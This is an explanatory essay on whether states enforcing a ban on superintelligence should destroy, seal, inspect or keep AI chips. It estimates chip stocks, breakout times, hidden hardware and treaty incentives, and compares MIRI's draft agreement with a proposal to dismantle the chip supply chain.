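# Destroying or keeping AI chips under a ban on superintelligence

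## The ban, the chips and the choice

A ban on superintelligence would be an international agreement that forbids anyone, temporarily or permanently, from developing AI far more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. States that agreed to one would have to decide what to do with the millions of specialised processors, called AI accelerators or AI chips, that companies now use to train and run AI models. Destroying the chips would mean that anyone who later broke the ban needed more time, but it would be hard to undo. Keeping them under some form of control would allow present uses to continue and make it easier to reverse course, but it would leave somebody with the means to break the ban.

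The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation, has drafted a full text for such a ban. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to learn how to align superintelligent systems with human interests before building them, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They want a halt until the alignment problem is solved, which could take decades. They add that people who doubt the extinction argument might still support a halt for fear of war, mass unemployment or misuse. They concede that the political will for a halt does not yet exist.

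As of early December 2026, no government has adopted MIRI's draft or the rival idea of dismantling the chips and the factories that make them. The nearest thing to a negotiation is a series of talks between the United States and China. At a Washington summit in September, the two countries agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred word for AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026), *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, and the Chinese government's statement on the same talks uses "AI" throughout. The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. They signed nothing binding, and Trump intended to leave regulation "exactly where it is", according to Mills (2026), *Trump-Xi Summit Yields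 AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. Trump and Xi later agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. None of this limits training runs or chips. MIRI's *Summary* of its draft sketches a path to adoption in which governments open such channels before they negotiate any limit on training, and by then each should already be tracking the AI chips on its own territory.

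### Why a ban would work through chips

An AI chip does simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition, running a huge number of operations at once. The leading examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors (GPUs, descended from graphics chips), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the industry. Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip released in 2022 at about $34,000, is the usual standard of comparison. Companies use these chips to train a model, which means setting the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour, and then to run it for users. Training a leading model takes far more hardware than running one.

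Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4 as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. If an H100 sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, around 40% of its rated speed at 16-bit precision, one chip would need about 40,000 years for that run, while a hundred thousand working together would need about five months.

Sites of that size are hard to hide. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, written with MIRI's governance team for the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares one chip's power draw to that of an average American home and a large data centre's to that of a small city. Satellites can pick out the buildings, their heat and their power lines. A state could put a data centre inside a mountain and run it on diesel, but powering 10,000 chips would take roughly a tank truck of fuel every day,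 and powering 200,000 would take twenty.

New chips are even easier to track, because so few firms can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading-edge AI chips, three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The main exception is the Chinese firm Huawei, which builds its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. These made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

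Software is harder to control than chips, since anyone can copy a file. Advances in software also weaken control through chips. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less computation, so a hardware limit that is safe today may not be safe in five years. For this reason, MIRI's draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods. Inspectors would find it much harder to check for such research than to check server racks.

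The draft's core rules would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Post-training, the further training of an existing model, would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. These limits are severe. Grok 4 took about 500 times the upper threshold, and Scher and colleagues estimate that even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its efficient training, took four times that threshold.

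To enforce the limits, states would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 of hardware in 2025, into monitored facilities. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a single cluster below the line is of little use for cheating unless it can be combined with many others. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by unanimous consent. A technical body under the council would track chips, inspect sites and update the thresholds. Chip factories would operate under that body's monitoring or shut down.

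### How many chips there are, and where

AI chips differ so much in power that the number of chips is a poor measure of total computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database therefore converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the chips' specifications, and real performance can differ from these.

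Epoch AI estimates that companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, after the stock tripled that year. Growth has since slowed a little. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 report that computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. At that rate, the stock would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. This figure is an extrapolation. Most of Epoch AI's own ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and an error of that size would put the total anywhere from 33 to 75 million.

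A treaty that comes a year later has to deal with two and a half times as much hardware. At this rate of growth, about three-fifths of the chips are always less than a year old, so recent sales records cover most of what inspectors would have to find.

Two estimates of the cost per H100-equivalent give a rough range for the value of the stock. Epoch AI puts the capital costs of an American data centre with about 700,000 H100-equivalents at $35 billion, or $50,000 each. MIRI's figure of $500,000 for 16 H100-equivalents is about $31,000 each for the hardware alone. The 20 million H100-equivalents of late 2025 would therefore have cost between $600 billion and $1 trillion, and 50 million would cost between $1.5 trillion and $2.5 trillion at the same prices. The true sum is probably towards the lower end, because newer chips deliver more computation per dollar. The think tank IFP reported that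 Nvidia's chief executive expects the company to sell at least $1 trillion of its two newest chip families through 2027, so the order of magnitude is about right.

Since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States, 10% to China (including the chips China makes itself) and 18% to other countries, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. In a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, that would be about 36 million in the United States, 5 million in China and 9 million elsewhere. The gap is widening. The American share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), which uses the same data. China's share is larger by number of chips, at 18%, but many of them are weaker models. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

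If the two leading parties each had to destroy half their chips, the United States would therefore lose about 18 million H100-equivalents and China about 2.5 million. The American lead would remain seven to one.

The Chinese figure is the less certain of the two. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Public data on the world's other chips is also incomplete. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database, built from satellite images and permits, covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of world capacity. Governments would find much more through their intelligence services and the companies' own books. Even so, any agreement would begin with a hidden stock of unknown size alongside the declared stock that inspectors have counted.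 A decision to destroy or keep chips can apply only to the declared stock.

### Who might break the ban

A defector here is any state or group that works towards superintelligence despite the ban. There are three kinds of defector, depending on their relation to the agreement, and destroying or keeping the declared chips affects each kind differently.

A cheating member stays in the agreement and breaks it in secret. It might gather hidden chips in an unmarked building, or misuse inspected chips while inspectors believe those chips are serving ordinary customers. Destroying the declared stock prevents only the misuse of inspected chips.

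The choice between destroying and keeping chips matters most when a state withdraws openly, because it then has no need to hide what it does. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the other parties may take steps to ensure that the departing state does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. But a government that has decided to leave might not wait, and its police and army could seize any chips on its soil. For the United States or China, that would mean millions of chips.

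Rules about declared chips don't cover a state that never joined, because it has declared none. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The roughly 9 million H100-equivalents outside the two countries are spread across many states, but a run using 100,000 chips would need little more than 1% of them. The draft therefore lets members respond to outsiders with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

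### Four things to do with a counted chip

Once inspectors have counted a chip, the parties have four options. They can destroy it, or switch it off and store it under seals that inspectors check. They can keep it running under inspection for permitted work, such as serving existing models. Or they can place it where a rival can disable it, for instance on the rival's territory or within range of its weapons. When each side can wreck the other's chips if the deal collapses, the arrangement is called mutually assured compute destruction.

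| Choice | Present uses | If the state where the chips stand withdraws | If the parties lift the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy | End | It has to make, buy or smuggle new chips | Industry has to rebuild the stock |
| Switch off and seal | Stop | It can break the seals and reconnect the chips | Operators reconnect the chips |
| Run under inspection | Continue within limits | It can expel the inspectors and use working data centres at once | Operators drop the limits |
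| Keep within a rival's reach | Can continue | The rival can disable the chips, if it acts in time | Operators carry on, if nobody has struck |

The parties could apply different rules to different chips. They could destroy the newest, seal some of the others and leave the rest in use in hospitals and offices.

The published proposals differ on whether to keep existing chips. MIRI's draft would gather them into monitored facilities, where they could run existing models. It provides for supervised destruction but does not require it across the board, and a facility must shut down if inspectors cannot verify what its chips are doing. *If Anyone Builds It* likewise treats monitoring existing chips as a challenge, "but not an insurmountable one", though it presents its suggestions as first-draft guesses. An essay from April 2026 instead proposes that governments get rid of both the chips and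 the advanced factories, compensate the owners and check one another's compliance. The practical difference between the two approaches depends on how much sooner a defector could build superintelligence with the declared chips than without them.

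## How long a defector needs, with the chips and without them

A defector that already holds working chips can skip the slowest part of the job, which is getting them. It still has to do research and then a final training run. Only the run is easy to calculate:

Training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × effective FLOP per second per chip)

Chips in a cluster run below their rated speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 works with 8-bit numbers at half its rated speed, or about 10^15 operations per second. Sixteen of them would then need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts under MIRI's draft, and two years to reach 10^24, where the prohibition starts. At the slower 16-bit rate, the same chips would need five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues call their assumptions "realistic but optimistic". A government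 planning against a competent defector should use the faster 8-bit rate.

Suppose a state seizes a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents, which together perform 10^20 operations per second. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 12 days, and one of 10^27 FLOP would take 116 days. Repeating the Grok 4 training run would take about two months, compared with five months at the 16-bit rate.

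| H100-equivalents working together | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 200 years | 2,000 years | 20,000 years |
| 10,000 | 116 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 3 years |
| 750,000 | 1.5 days | 15 days | 5 months |
| 5 million (roughly China's stock) | 6 hours | 2 days | 23 days |

The bottom row is a theoretical limit, since those chips are spread across many buildings and no network connects them all. Epoch AI made a similar calculation for an American national project and found that 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. Electricity would be a serious obstacle. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts, so 27 million would need about 27 gigawatts.

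### What the training run leaves out

Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take, so none of these figures is a breakout time. A run of 10^26 FLOP is no longer unusual. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 was the first model to pass that mark, in February 2025, and projects that about 30 models will have passed it by the start of 2027. A defector that spent 12 days repeating such a run with known methods would get a model similar to those that companies already sell.

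To go further it would need a much larger run, a better method or both, and finding a better method takes experiments, which also use chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project, estimates in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that leading companies devote perhaps half of their computing budgets to research and training. The rest serves customers. Breakout time is therefore closer to this sum:

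Breakout time = time to get chips + time for research + time for the final training run

The terms can overlap, and failed runs or repairs add to them. The first term is close to zero for a state that seizes a working data centre. The second, research time, depends on how near the leading developers were when the ban began, whether the defector has their staff and code, and how much existing AI models can help. If a training run of 10^27 operations were enough and the method were already known, the seized site would need about four months. If not known, the method could take much longer to develop than the run itself.

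Keeping chips can also shorten breakout time over the years. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in July 2026, the United States and China slow AI development under mutual inspection but continue to build data centres. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if developers in that scenario were a year from superintelligence in 2029, they might be only a month away by 2033, because the stock of chips would have grown and the models improved. A strict ban would stop models from improving, but chips could still accumulate. MIRI's draft therefore allows its Executive Council to cap annual production, so that factories can replace ageing chips without enlarging the stock available to a state that leaves.

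### Starting again without a chip industry

Scher and colleagues raise the objection that keeping chips makes breakout too quick. They write that if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need "a decade or more" to build what it needed. *If Anyone Builds It* likewise estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to replicate the supply chain. Neither work breaks its estimate into steps. The history of the separate steps supports these estimates for the most advanced chips, but much less clearly for chips a generation or two behind.

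Building a chip factory alone takes much less than a decade. TSMC started building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production there in late 2024. It had experienced engineers, a proven process and machines it could buy. A defector starting after the machine suppliers had closed would have to make the machines first.

The hardest of these to make is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with the technology appeared only in 2019. It now builds about 60 machines a year, each costing $200 million to $400 million, with optics that only the German firm Zeiss can make. A second country would already know that the method works. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in Shenzhen, some of them formerly of ASML, had completed a prototype early that year. It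 could generate the light but had not yet produced working chips. The government was aiming to have them by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Since the programme was about six years old, that implies nine to eleven years from start to first chips, even with parts bought from older foreign machines. Without such parts, a decade looks like a reasonable or even low estimate.

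But a defector may not need EUV. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend chips on older lithography machines, because export controls keep EUV machines out of China. Analysts generally regard the Ascend 910C as comparable to the H100, and American officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. That is a small number by American standards, but half a year's output would fill the 100,000-chip site in the example above. The older machines also make chips for phones, cars and industrial equipment, so for demolition to delay a defector by a full decade, governments would have to scrap or closely supervise much of the ordinary chip industry too.

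Two other bottlenecks could delay a state that had lithography machines. One is high-bandwidth memory, although Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend chips due in 2026 would use memory of its own design. The other is advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC dominates this step and that no other company matches its scale or yield. A defector needs all of these inputs, so its timeline depends on whichever takes longest to obtain.

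Even with a large, state-backed chip programme, China was still far from self-sufficient in 2026. According to IFP, Chinese customers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so these orders represented about ten times the computing power of Huawei's estimated output for 2025. In April the China specialist Kyle Chan told a US House committee that a shortage of computing power, caused by export controls and limited capital, still constrained Chinese AI laboratories. But these laboratories were short of what they needed to compete with American companies at full scale. A defector under a ban would have no such competitors, so it could settle for fewer and slower chips.

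### If the factories survive

Destroying the chips but leaving the factories intact would delay a defector far less. If the world's stock grows from 20 million to 50 million H100-equivalents during 2026, as the trend suggests, the industry is adding about 30 million a year, or about 80,000 a day. At that rate, it could replace 100,000 in little more than a day and the entire stock of late 2025 in eight months. The first chips would take longer to arrive, because a wafer takes several months to process and package.

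The table below combines these estimates. It leaves out research time, and it assumes that the defector controls whatever survives.

| What the defector starts with | Time to obtain 100,000 H100-equivalents | With a 10^27 FLOP run added |
|---|---|---|
| A working data centre | None | About 4 months |
| Factories with the whole industry's present output | Several months | Under a year |
| A production line like Huawei's in 2025 | Six months or more | About a year |
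| Lithography machines and memory, but no factory | 3 to 4 years | About 4 years |
| None of the supply chain | A decade or more | A decade or more |

Few states could obtain what the second row describes, since most leading chip factories are in Taiwan. China already has what the third row describes. The US government could seize plants on American soil, but these still depend on foreign memory and machines.

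Governments could also control the factories instead of demolishing them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that governments could halt production if tracking failed, because so few plants matter, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because of its size and complexity. Controlling the factories would work against a secret cheat or a state with no chip industry, but it would do little against a state that expels the inspectors and restarts its own plant. Scher and colleagues expect destroying chips to lengthen the breakout time because a rogue actor would first have to learn to make them, so the extra time depends on what happens to the factories. They doubt that it is worth shutting off every AI chip, because they think states can track chips and verify their use.

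### The chips nobody declared

*AI 2040: Plan A* estimates that the United States and China could together trace 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 1.5% hidden. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that most chips sit in data centres too large to hide, and that investigators can trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress would be in large data centres owned by big companies, though he called the figure "a bit uncertain".

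The 98.5% is a forecast of what two cooperating governments could achieve, and the public evidence so far suggests that a larger share would be unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million, of which 15.7 million have a known corporate owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. They expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is 5% of the total and more than three times the share in *Plan A*. Governments with access to company books would presumably do better than outside researchers.

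Smuggling tests the customer records more directly, since smugglers set out to falsify them. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted to China by the end of 2025. That was 1.5% of the world's stock at the time, and the report's median estimate of the true total is about 3%. Some smuggled chips may be running in data centres that both governments know about. But if Beijing declared only the chips it had acquired openly, Washington's count would omit about a third of the Chinese stock.

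If 1.5% of a world stock of 50 million H100-equivalents were hidden, that would be 750,000 H100-equivalents. Destroying half of the declared chips would raise the hidden share to 3%. Destroying 90% would raise it to 13%, and destroying 99% would raise it to 60%. If the parties destroyed every chip they had counted, the hidden chips would make up almost all the AI computing power left in the world. But the number of hidden chips would be the same in each case, and so would the time their owner needs.

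By the training formula, a defector with 750,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in 15 days, which is alarmingly short. Gathering that many chips in one place would be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site of 100,000 would be hard to conceal, though they can't rule out a hidden site of that size. It would need 116 days for the same run.

Yet *Plan A* estimates that a hidden project with the missing 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and a decisive advantage over its rivals, as Alexander reports in *Introducing Plan A*. The difference comes from research. In the plan's worked example, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. That is roughly a thirtieth of what a leading company had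 before the deal. Suppose such a company had been one year from superintelligence. The hidden project would then need 30 years if the speed of research rises in proportion to computing power, or five and a half if it rises only with the square root. The plan's estimate lies between the two, and no experiment has settled which assumption is closer to the truth.

The team estimates a roughly 10% chance that a hidden project would match the top human experts by 2040 without being detected, but its confidence is limited, and it says its members had differing intuitions about the whole question. Kokotajlo argued to 80,000 Hours that anyone who believes a hidden project could succeed in two years with so few chips should also believe that an open one, with vastly more, could succeed in months. By his argument, if hidden projects would be that fast, the present race is already extremely dangerous.

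This argument is somewhat reassuring under *Plan A*, where lawful projects keep advancing and stay ahead of any cheat. It is less reassuring under a ban, which halts lawful projects whether or not their chips are kept. One reader asked why governments would not simply dismantle the supply chain. The team replied that this might be as good as *Plan A* or better, but that a hidden project with 100,000 chips could then become a real strategic advantage. Whether retained chips could restore the balance depends on what they can do after a cheat is discovered.

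Hidden chips lose value as they age. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically have a lifecycle of only a few years. Part of the reason is obsolescence, which would matter less if nobody were making better chips, but worn-out parts would still need replacing. Controlling the factories therefore weakens a hidden project over time, while destroying the declared chips does not.

### Better methods and released models

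All the times so far assume that algorithms do not improve. RAND reports that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a 2.8-fold fall per year, close to the threefold fall that Scher and colleagues use. Both figures describe a period before AI systems did much of the research themselves, so the pace today may be faster.

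At a factor of three a year, a system that takes 10^27 FLOP to train now would take about 4 × 10^24 after five years and 1.7 × 10^22 after ten. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities, would need eight years to train the system at the five-year figure and 12 days at the ten-year figure. A decade of such progress would help a defector more than seizing a data centre would today. It would also weaken the rebuilding estimate, because a state that had lost its whole chip industry would need only a handful of chips ten years later.

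Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, about as much as two years of ordinary progress. Scher and colleagues worry most about such jumps because inspectors would have little warning.

The value of destroying chips therefore depends heavily on the research ban. If the ban slowed progress to a quarter of its historical pace, the requirement would fall 16-fold in ten years instead of 59,000-fold. Destroying chips might also slow research, because testing new methods takes chips. One participant in the debate over *Plan A* thinks heavy restrictions on the chip supply could in many cases cause a delay of 15 to 30 years even if research remained legal. Another argues that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large scale, so people with few chips would gain little from it. Some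 researchers, however, expect the decisive ideas to come from experiments with small models on modest hardware. If they are right, destroying data centres would barely affect the most dangerous research.

Existing models also shorten the time a defector needs. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set in training, anyone can copy them, and no one can recall the copies, even under a treaty. A group with 16 H100s would need eight years to train DeepSeek-R1 again, but it can download the trained model. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so released models could also help a defector's researchers even where large clusters no longer exist.

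MIRI accepts in its draft that states can't stop people from using these models. The draft sets a separate limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, to keep people from improving the models much. A defector with 16 H100s would need 73 days to reach that limit. On a seized site with 100,000 H100s it would take 17 minutes, so the limit is no obstacle to a state in open breach. Released weights also limit how far any rollback can go, because even if companies deleted their unreleased models, a defector would still start from the best public one. An estimate from September 2026 puts the leading open models six to eight months behind the best closed ones.

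### Setting the limits by breakout time

That estimate comes from a proposal, published shortly before the Trump–Xi summit, to base an AI agreement on breakout time. It is modeled on Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers, which capped Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium so that the country would need at least a year to produce enough material for a bomb. The AI agreement would cap how capable models could be and how many chips any one holder could have, so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capability. The proposal defines dangerous capability as AI that can improve itself without human help or that enables attacks with biological weapons.

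The target deliberately includes a margin because breakout time is hard to estimate, and the aim is to be confident that governments will have at least one year to react. An agreement designed to provide three years might provide only one, while an agreement designed to provide one year might provide only four months.

Breakout time is easier to plan for with uranium than with AI. Each kilogram of uranium takes about the same work to enrich, and having enriched some doesn't speed up the rest. An AI model can help build its successor, so the last fifth of the progress toward a dangerous model may take less time than the fifth before it. A ban that allowed models just short of the dangerous level would therefore leave very little breakout time, even if every permitted model was safe in itself. An AI agreement would also begin with tens of millions of chips already in use, whereas Iran had no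 bomb when it agreed to its nuclear deal.

The author estimates that, at the present rate, AI will be able to improve itself in one to two years. That is already less than the target, so freezing development at its current level would not be enough. The author would destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and two of Anthropic's strongest models, and would tighten the limits again whenever a more efficient method leaked or somebody released a model above the permitted level.

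The Iran nuclear deal is weak evidence that such an arrangement would last, since it barely survived two years, as Alexander notes in *Introducing Plan A*. The proposal attributes this to politics rather than the breakout rule, which is plausible, but an AI agreement would face political changes too. An AI agreement would also lack an equivalent of the known quantity of uranium needed for a bomb. Inspectors can calculate the available computation from the number of chips and the time they run, but they can't tell how much would produce superintelligence. If their estimate of that amount is off by a factor of ten, their estimate of the training time will be too.

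Even so, the rule shows how negotiators could allow more chips in exchange for stricter limits on models. In the proposal's purely illustrative example, a ban that permits GPT-6 and a given number of chips per holder might have about the same breakout time as one that permits twice as many chips but only Fable 5.0, an earlier and weaker Anthropic model. On that reasoning, the number of chips states could safely keep depends partly on which models they are willing to delete.

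## What destruction commits a state to

Destroying chips limits later governments as well as the present one. The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by visibly giving up the option to back down, because keeping it invites pressure to use it. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he retells how the Greek general Xenophon, retreating from the Persians, reached a ravine that his army could hardly cross. The position alarmed one of his officers, but Xenophon welcomed it because soldiers with no way out would have to win.

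A government that joins a ban has a similar problem with its own future decisions. The plan that is best today stops being the best choice when the time comes to carry it out, which economists call time inconsistency. In their 1977 analysis of the problem, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of houses on a flood plain. A government that wants nobody to build there announces that it will never pay for flood defences. People build anyway, because they correctly expect the government to protect the houses once they exist.

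A ban on superintelligence could fail in the same way. A government might sign it sincerely, then five years later discover a rival's secret project or lose an election to a party that thinks the danger is exaggerated. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that changed its mind after destroying its chips and factories would have to spend years rebuilding them.

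### What a rival learns and what a successor cannot do

Destroying AI chips can give a rival evidence about the present government's intentions, take an option away from later governments, or both.

Destroying AI chips gives a rival visible evidence of good faith, because a government that planned to cheat would be reluctant to scrap a large amount of useful hardware. At the prices used earlier, half the American stock, or 18 million H100-equivalents, cost between about $560 billion and $900 billion. The evidence is weaker than that price suggests, because AI chips age quickly and a government that scraps three-year-old hardware gives up little. A government with a large hidden stock can also give up chips more easily than an honest one.

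Whether destruction prevents a restart depends on what is destroyed, not on what rivals believe. A state that secretly dismantled its chips and factories would reassure no rival, but its next government would have nothing to restart. If it publicly crushed its chips but kept its factories running, it might reassure a rival, but it would delay its next government only by months.

The value of the delay depends on how long a country's wish to leave the ban lasts. Suppose a country changes its government every four years, and each government has a 10% chance of wanting to leave. Over 20 years, the chance that at least one of the five governments wants to leave is 41%. With working chips, that government might finish the forbidden system in one term. If the country had to rebuild for ten years first, the project would need the support of three governments in a row, and the chance of getting three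 consecutive willing governments among the five is 0.3%.

That calculation overstates the protection from destruction, because it treats each government's view as independent. A war or a rival's secret project that leads one government to leave will probably still worry the next. If 70% of willing governments have willing successors, and the overall rate stays at 10%, the two figures become 21% and 8%. The probabilities are invented, but the comparison suggests that destruction protects best against short-lived changes of mind. Destruction would therefore constrain a country with frequent elections more than one whose leader stays for twenty years and can finish a ten-year project. American negotiators would have reason to raise this difference.

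### The case for dismantling the supply chain

In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2026) argues for getting rid of both the chips and the advanced factories. He was responding to a documentary that, in his view, offered only a choice between governments watching everything people do and terrorists using AI to kill billions with biological weapons. He sees removing the hardware as a third possibility, since recent progress in AI has come largely from enormous spending on it. Governments would compensate the companies and pay a premium to people who handed in uncounted chips. They might have to monitor former chip engineers, but not the whole population.

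His second argument is that while powerful chips remain, each government has to worry that someone is misusing them, which tempts it to spy on everybody or to build the dangerous system first. He also fears that if governments do nothing until a disaster, they will then panic and bomb data centres, perhaps starting a world war.

He adds that the plan works less well the longer governments wait, because chip-making skills spread and freely available models improve. Any round-up will also miss some hardware. If it misses 1.5% of the world's chips, waiting from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026 raises the number missed from about 300,000 H100-equivalents to about 750,000.

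The proposal is vague about how much of the chip industry would have to shut down. One reader asked whether TSMC would close altogether, since Krueger expects people to keep buying phones and laptops but also mentions shutting mines. Krueger thinks consumers could give up a decade of progress in AI hardware and lose little except AI. But if ordinary chip-making continued, a defector could still return to making AI chips, though more slowly, with older machines like SMIC's.

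The argument about surveillance also depends on stopping research. Scher and colleagues point out that as algorithms improve, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks at the same pace. At the historical rate, their limit of 16 H100s would have to drop to a fifth of one H100 after four years. According to MIRI, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would by then cover many home computers. Governments would have to monitor those computers or accept the risk, even if they had destroyed every data centre.

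### The case for keeping the chips in use

Scher and colleagues considered destruction about five months before Krueger's essay appeared. They concluded that a longer breakout time was not clearly worth the loss of the chips, though they admit that their draft may not strike the best balance between benefits and drawbacks. One of their reasons is that access to chips gives reluctant states an incentive to join. Under the draft, members may own AI chips and run existing models under supervision, while outsiders can buy neither chips nor the machines that make them. If members had to destroy their chips, the treaty would offer them only the safety of the ban itself.

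They don't rule out destruction. They consider moving today's chips to monitored sites the only feasible alternative to destroying the whole stock, because the chips have such limited security features. If monitoring failed, their reasoning would support Krueger's plan.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether inspectors can tell what a chip is doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model required much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could prevent training by allowing only slow cables. They would find it harder to check that a finished model is not helping someone design a better one. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter much, but warned that inspection could become far harder, or even impossible, if models improved before a ban began. Models have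 improved a lot since then, which weakens the case for keeping chips in use.

Inspection also has to lead to action. A state that seized a data centre might need about four months to develop superintelligence. If other governments would reliably stop it in that time, the world could keep the benefits of the chips at an acceptable risk. If they would spend those months arguing, dismantling the chips would be well worth losing every permitted use, because it could delay the state by a decade or more. The draft requires doubtful chips to be switched off, which deals with a failure of inspection but not with a state that expels the inspectors.

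Both positions also assume that the research ban holds.

### What survives when the chips are gone

A crushed chip cannot be repaired, but a state can still reverse the policy by acquiring new ones. How long that takes depends on what happens to the factories, designs, engineers and AI models.

Closing the factories adds far more delay than destroying the chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that additional manufacturing capacity takes years to build even now, when a chip shortage gives companies strong reason to build quickly.

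Chip designs are computer files. A government can order companies to delete them, but nobody can prove that no copy remains. The same is true of unreleased AI models, and nobody can recall the released ones. A state that resumed work after ten years would have a proven chip design and a trained model to start from.

Skills are easier to lose. Krueger notes that no single TSMC employee knows how to make the most advanced chips; only the company as a whole does. If the company closed, its knowledge would decay as people retired or forgot. The United States lost this kind of knowledge after it stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads, around 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records and few of the original staff, and it took years to relearn how to make the material.

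But skilled people can sell what they know while they still remember it. Scher and colleagues, writing about AI researchers, cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not help other countries build bombs. Governments that closed the chip industry would need a similar programme for its engineers, probably for most of their careers.

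Even a thorough dismantling would therefore buy years or decades, after which a determined state could build the industry again.

### How two unequal holders could divide the cuts

By the estimates given earlier, the United States has about 36 million H100-equivalents and China about 5 million. The table compares three rules for cutting these stocks. China destroys 4 million under each rule, so the rules differ only in how many the United States destroys.

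| Rule | United States destroys | United States keeps | China keeps | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 0 | 36 million | 5 million | 7 to 1 |
| Equal numbers (4 million each) | 4 million (11%) | 32 million | 1 million | 32 to 1 |
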